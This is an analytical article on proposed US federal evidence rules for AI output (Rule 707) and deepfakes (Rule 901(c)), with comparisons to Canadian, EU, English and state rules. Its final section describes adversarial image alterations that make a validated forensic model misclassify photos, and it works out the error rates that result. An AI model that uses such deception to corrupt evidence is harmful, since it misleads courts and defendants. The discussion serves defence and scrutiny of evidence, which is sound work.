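### Proposed Rule 707

The advisory committee began studying AI evidence in 2023 and proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the proposed rule, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony.

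In June 2025, the committee's parent body, the Standing Committee, voted to publish the draft for comment. The Justice Department cast the only vote against, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The draft was published in August, and the committee held two public hearings in January 2026.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda book for the May 2026 meeting. According to the meeting's minutes, 59 arrived by the February deadline. Of those, three supported the rule without reservations, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

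On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to send the rule forward. Members preferred a revised draft, but the changes were large enough to require another round of public comment. They chose to hear from AI experts and practising lawyers first, at an autumn meeting.

### What the revised draft would require

The revision replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. It also states Rule 702's four requirements in the new rule instead of referring to them.

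The committee considered three ways of handling experts. One would always require an expert to show the judge that the output was reliable. The strictest would also require an expert at trial, where the other side could cross-examine the expert. Members preferred the third, under which the party ordinarily has to provide an expert but the judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee's examples of such proof are convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

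Under the draft guidance, a judge should usually reject output from a system that nobody can explain. But an expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it makes few errors. This seems reasonable for large neural networks, since even a developer often can't explain a particular answer. But the quality of validation studies is then very important, because a poor one could lead a court to admit a conclusion that nobody understands.

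The party offering AI evidence would have to give reasonable notice so the other side could respond. There is an exception for facts that courts can accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps.

Under the middle version, an expert might satisfy the judge before trial, perhaps in writing, and the jury might then see the output without anyone to cross-examine about it. The draft guidance suggests warning jurors that machine output can be wrong, but this may have only a limited effect, as with the warnings about fabricated video.

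### Objections and replies

The Justice Department argues that the problem has not yet appeared in court and that judges can already demand an expert when they need one. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders already see this kind of evidence. She said that a straightforward copy of a phone, made with the forensic software Cellebrite, may not need an expert, but that an AI tool's conclusions about patterns or relationships in the copied messages should face the same scrutiny as an expert's opinion.

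Owens's distinction also partly addresses the complaint that the original draft was too broad. "Machine-generated" could have covered emails and phone extractions. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. The committee's definition requires courts to decide whether software counts as AI, which the Justice Department expects to be hard for tools that mix AI with older techniques. Roth's wording may be better because it depends on what the software produced.

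The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, as LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports. This is true when an expert testifies, but Roth told the committee that a judge could currently admit an analytical conclusion from Cellebrite through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

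The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the published text of the rule would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. The rule sets out how to offer AI output without an expert, which might look like an invitation to do so. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", so the rule would add a test where there may be none.

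Roth is right about the current rules, but the foundation is worried about how lawyers would behave under a new rule, and nobody can test that before the rule exists. The revised draft reduces the risk by ordinarily requiring an expert.

Some commenters wanted separate standards for AI. One objection in testimony at the committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) was that judges would otherwise have to translate language written for human experts into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee replied that if an expert relied on AI, separate standards would require the judge to apply one test to the expert and another to the software.

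### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would close the gap differently, according to the abstract of his article reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. The hearsay rule would generally exclude that testimony if the officer had heard the same thing from a neighbour.

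Bellin therefore proposes expanding the definition of hearsay to include AI statements. Courts would exclude these statements unless an exception applied, and he considers the existing exceptions surprisingly well suited to deciding which statements to admit.

This approach has the advantage of excluding AI output by default, under rules lawyers already know. The committee had thought hearsay law was a poor fit because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the original speaker in court, which is impossible with a model. Bellin's answer depends on the hearsay exceptions, which mostly reflect the circumstances in which people tend to make trustworthy statements. A model's error rate may have little to do with those circumstances. For example, courts often admit routine business records, so a laboratory that produced AI reports every day might argue that they qualify, although routine use doesn't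 make a report accurate.

The two approaches overlap in checking whether an AI system answers consistently. The committee's draft guidance suggests that a party could attack AI output by showing that the system had given inconsistent answers, a technique borrowed from hearsay law. The judge in *Matter of Weber* did much the same when he entered one question into Copilot on three computers.

### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

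Rule 707 would apply to output that everyone acknowledges came from AI. The committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for items that one side presents as genuine and the other calls a deepfake.

The party alleging a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had used generative AI to fabricate all or part of the item.

If the accuser succeeded, the party offering the video would have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognised the people in it would no longer be enough, because a good fake would show recognisable people too. If the judge admitted the video, the accuser could still argue to the jury that it was fake.

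Suppose a defendant claims that petrol station footage of him is a deepfake. Under the current rules, an attendant could get the footage before the jury by identifying the place and the man. Under the draft, the defendant might first show that the file came from an unknown account and that his phone was in another city. Prosecutors might then need the station's original recorder, or a witness who copied the footage from it.

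The first step may be either too hard or too easy. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could make the showing if good deepfakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, who drafts its rules, replied that the device a file came from, or its place among other files, might provide the evidence. Furman worried instead that a defendant might only need to swear that he wasn't the person in the video. Capra thought the judge would still have to decide whether that was enough.

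A party might also offer a detector's result at this stage. When fakes are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong, so a judge should ask how the detector performs on similar material before relying on a flag alone.

Some committee members don't see why AI fakes need their own rule when courts have dealt with forged signatures and edited photographs for years. Furman answered that deepfakes are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive as video or sound. His answer supports a higher standard for convincing fakes in general, but it is less clear why the standard should depend on the software, particularly when the parties may not know how the file was made.

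The draft does not directly address the "liar's dividend", the advantage a dishonest person gains when people know that any recording could be fake. Its accompanying note relies on existing rules, which already let judges stop lawyers from claiming without evidence that a recording is fake. In *United States v. Peterson*, an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

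### What federal judges have seen

The committee has held back Rule 901(c) partly because few federal judges report dealing with deepfakes. In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and judges from two specialised courts. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the results. Of the 931 judges who responded (45% of those invited), 15 had seen a party challenge a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake. Ten of the 15 had seen it only once in 2024 and 2025.

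Even that number may overstate how many real disputes there were. Only four judges gave enough detail for the researchers to find the case. One of those cases was about a zoomed-in clip of footage the court had already admitted, and the docket in another showed no dispute.

However, the survey counts only challenges, so it would miss a fabricated recording that fooled everyone, or one that led a defendant to plead guilty before anyone examined it. It also leaves out state courts, including the family courts where Furman thinks the problem may appear first.

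Among judges who had not seen a challenge, 82% would require some initial evidence before looking into one, and 55% wanted the rules to change. Of the 15 judges who had seen one, only five wanted a change. That might mean the existing rules work well enough in practice, but 15 judges are too few to tell.

### A false recording and an indictment in Texas

One of the judges pointed to a case in the Western District of Texas in which an informant gave the US government fabricated audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later asked the court to dismiss the case and gave no explanation.

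The court never ruled on whether the evidence was authentic. The details came out in open court only in January 2026, at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice in *United States v. Hernandez*. A search of court decisions for deepfakes would not have found the earlier case.

The survey's account doesn't establish that the informant used generative AI. The judge mentioned the case when asked about deepfakes, but ordinary editing or a staged recording could have had the same result.

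Draft Rule 901(c) would probably not have prevented the indictment. If the informant didn't use generative AI, the rule wouldn't apply. And apart from the rules on privilege, the federal evidence rules don't apply to grand juries, which decide whether to indict. To prevent the indictment, investigators would have had to check the recordings before relying on them.

### The October meeting and after

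The committee scheduled its discussion of both drafts for 15 October 2026 in Boston and planned one panel of AI experts and another of lawyers who handle civil and criminal cases. That month, the committee heard Shira Anderson's pessimistic prediction about detecting AI images.

No official record of the outcome seems to have been published by early December. Minutes tend to appear with the papers for the Standing Committee's next meeting. For example, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) included the previous November's minutes for a Standing Committee session in January. The next session is on 5 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

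Press coverage suggests that the project is losing momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, and cites concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. This is not a formal decision to abandon either draft. Bellin's abstract goes further, saying the federal proposal did not survive public comment, although the committee had revised Rule 707 and kept it under study.

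Neither rule would take effect for years. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years away. Until then, federal courts will have to rely on Rules 702 and 901, and the models whose output they rule on will have changed several times.

### Rules outside the federal courts

Canada has so far relied mainly on guidance. In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council issued guidance on how existing evidence law applies to AI and digital evidence. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, notes that it is not binding. The Council advises judges neither to accept a deepfake claim merely because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration. It cites as an example *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.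 Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems before they produce evidence. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that law enforcement uses to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or prosecutions. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. The Act also requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. This is an advantage over the American drafts, which don't mention attacks on a model.

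A tool that assesses whether a video is genuine seems to fit the Act's description. A model that only labels seized photographs fits it less clearly, although its mistakes could affect a case just as much. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Laboratories should check which date applies before relying on the Act's protections.

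England and Wales regulate forensic laboratories more directly. The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code, in force since October 2023, requires laboratories to validate the methods they use for the forensic activities it covers. Validation therefore starts before a case reaches court and doesn't depend on a lawyer objecting. A court can take a breach of the code into account, but a breach doesn't automatically make the evidence inadmissible.

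Utah and California passed laws in 2025 on police reports written with generative AI. Both require the report to disclose the use of AI and the officer to certify that they have reviewed the report. California also requires police to keep the first AI draft and a record of who used the tool and which recordings it processed. The draft could be valuable to the defence because it shows what the officer corrected or left alone. Disclosure alone doesn't show whether the report is accurate, and an officer who missed an error in the draft will certify it with the rest of the report.

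### When a validated model has been deceived

A model could pass a sound validation study with an error rate of 2% on ordinary photographs and still be wrong about an altered one. If a suspect has altered a picture of a car park so that models classify it as an empty beach, the model may report that the picture shows no vehicles, even though the examiner used the right version and settings.

The 2% no longer applies. If the alteration works on half of the pictures treated this way, and q is the share of altered pictures in a collection, the expected error rate is:

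(1 − q) × 2% + q × 50%

The validation study included no altered pictures, so the error rate was 2%. If 10% of the pictures on the phone are altered, the overall error rate rises to 6.8%. The error rate for an altered picture is 50%, and that picture may be the only one that matters to the case.

| Rule | How it could help | How the error could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 702 | The expert must show that the method worked reliably in this case | The judge accepts good results on ordinary photographs |
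| Revised Rule 707 (draft) | It applies a similar test when no expert testifies | Its guidance doesn't mention deliberate deception |
| Rule 901 | The party must show where the picture came from | The altered picture really did come from the phone |
| Rule 901(c) (draft) | The party must prove authenticity after a credible challenge | Someone can alter the pixels without generative AI |
| EU AI Act | The developer must address adversarial examples where appropriate | A new attack gets past the developer's protection |
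| Laws on AI-drafted police reports | The defence learns that AI wrote the draft | The officer believes the draft and signs it |

Rules 702 and 707 offer the best chance of challenging AI output in an American court, because both require that the method be reliably applied to the facts. A lawyer could argue that photographs from a study's volunteers differ too much from files that a suspect controlled. To answer that, the laboratory would need to show that it had tested the model on altered pictures and planted text as well as ordinary evidence, and that someone had checked the picture in question without relying on the model.

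That argument is only available if someone offers the model's conclusion in court. When a deceived model leaves a photograph off a shortlist, there may be no exhibit, no expert and no notice to the other side. Rules on admissibility don't apply to a photograph that nobody has offered as evidence, and the prosecution may never learn that it exists. If the photograph would have helped the defence, the defence's best protection is access to the complete copy of the phone, and the time and money to search it independently.
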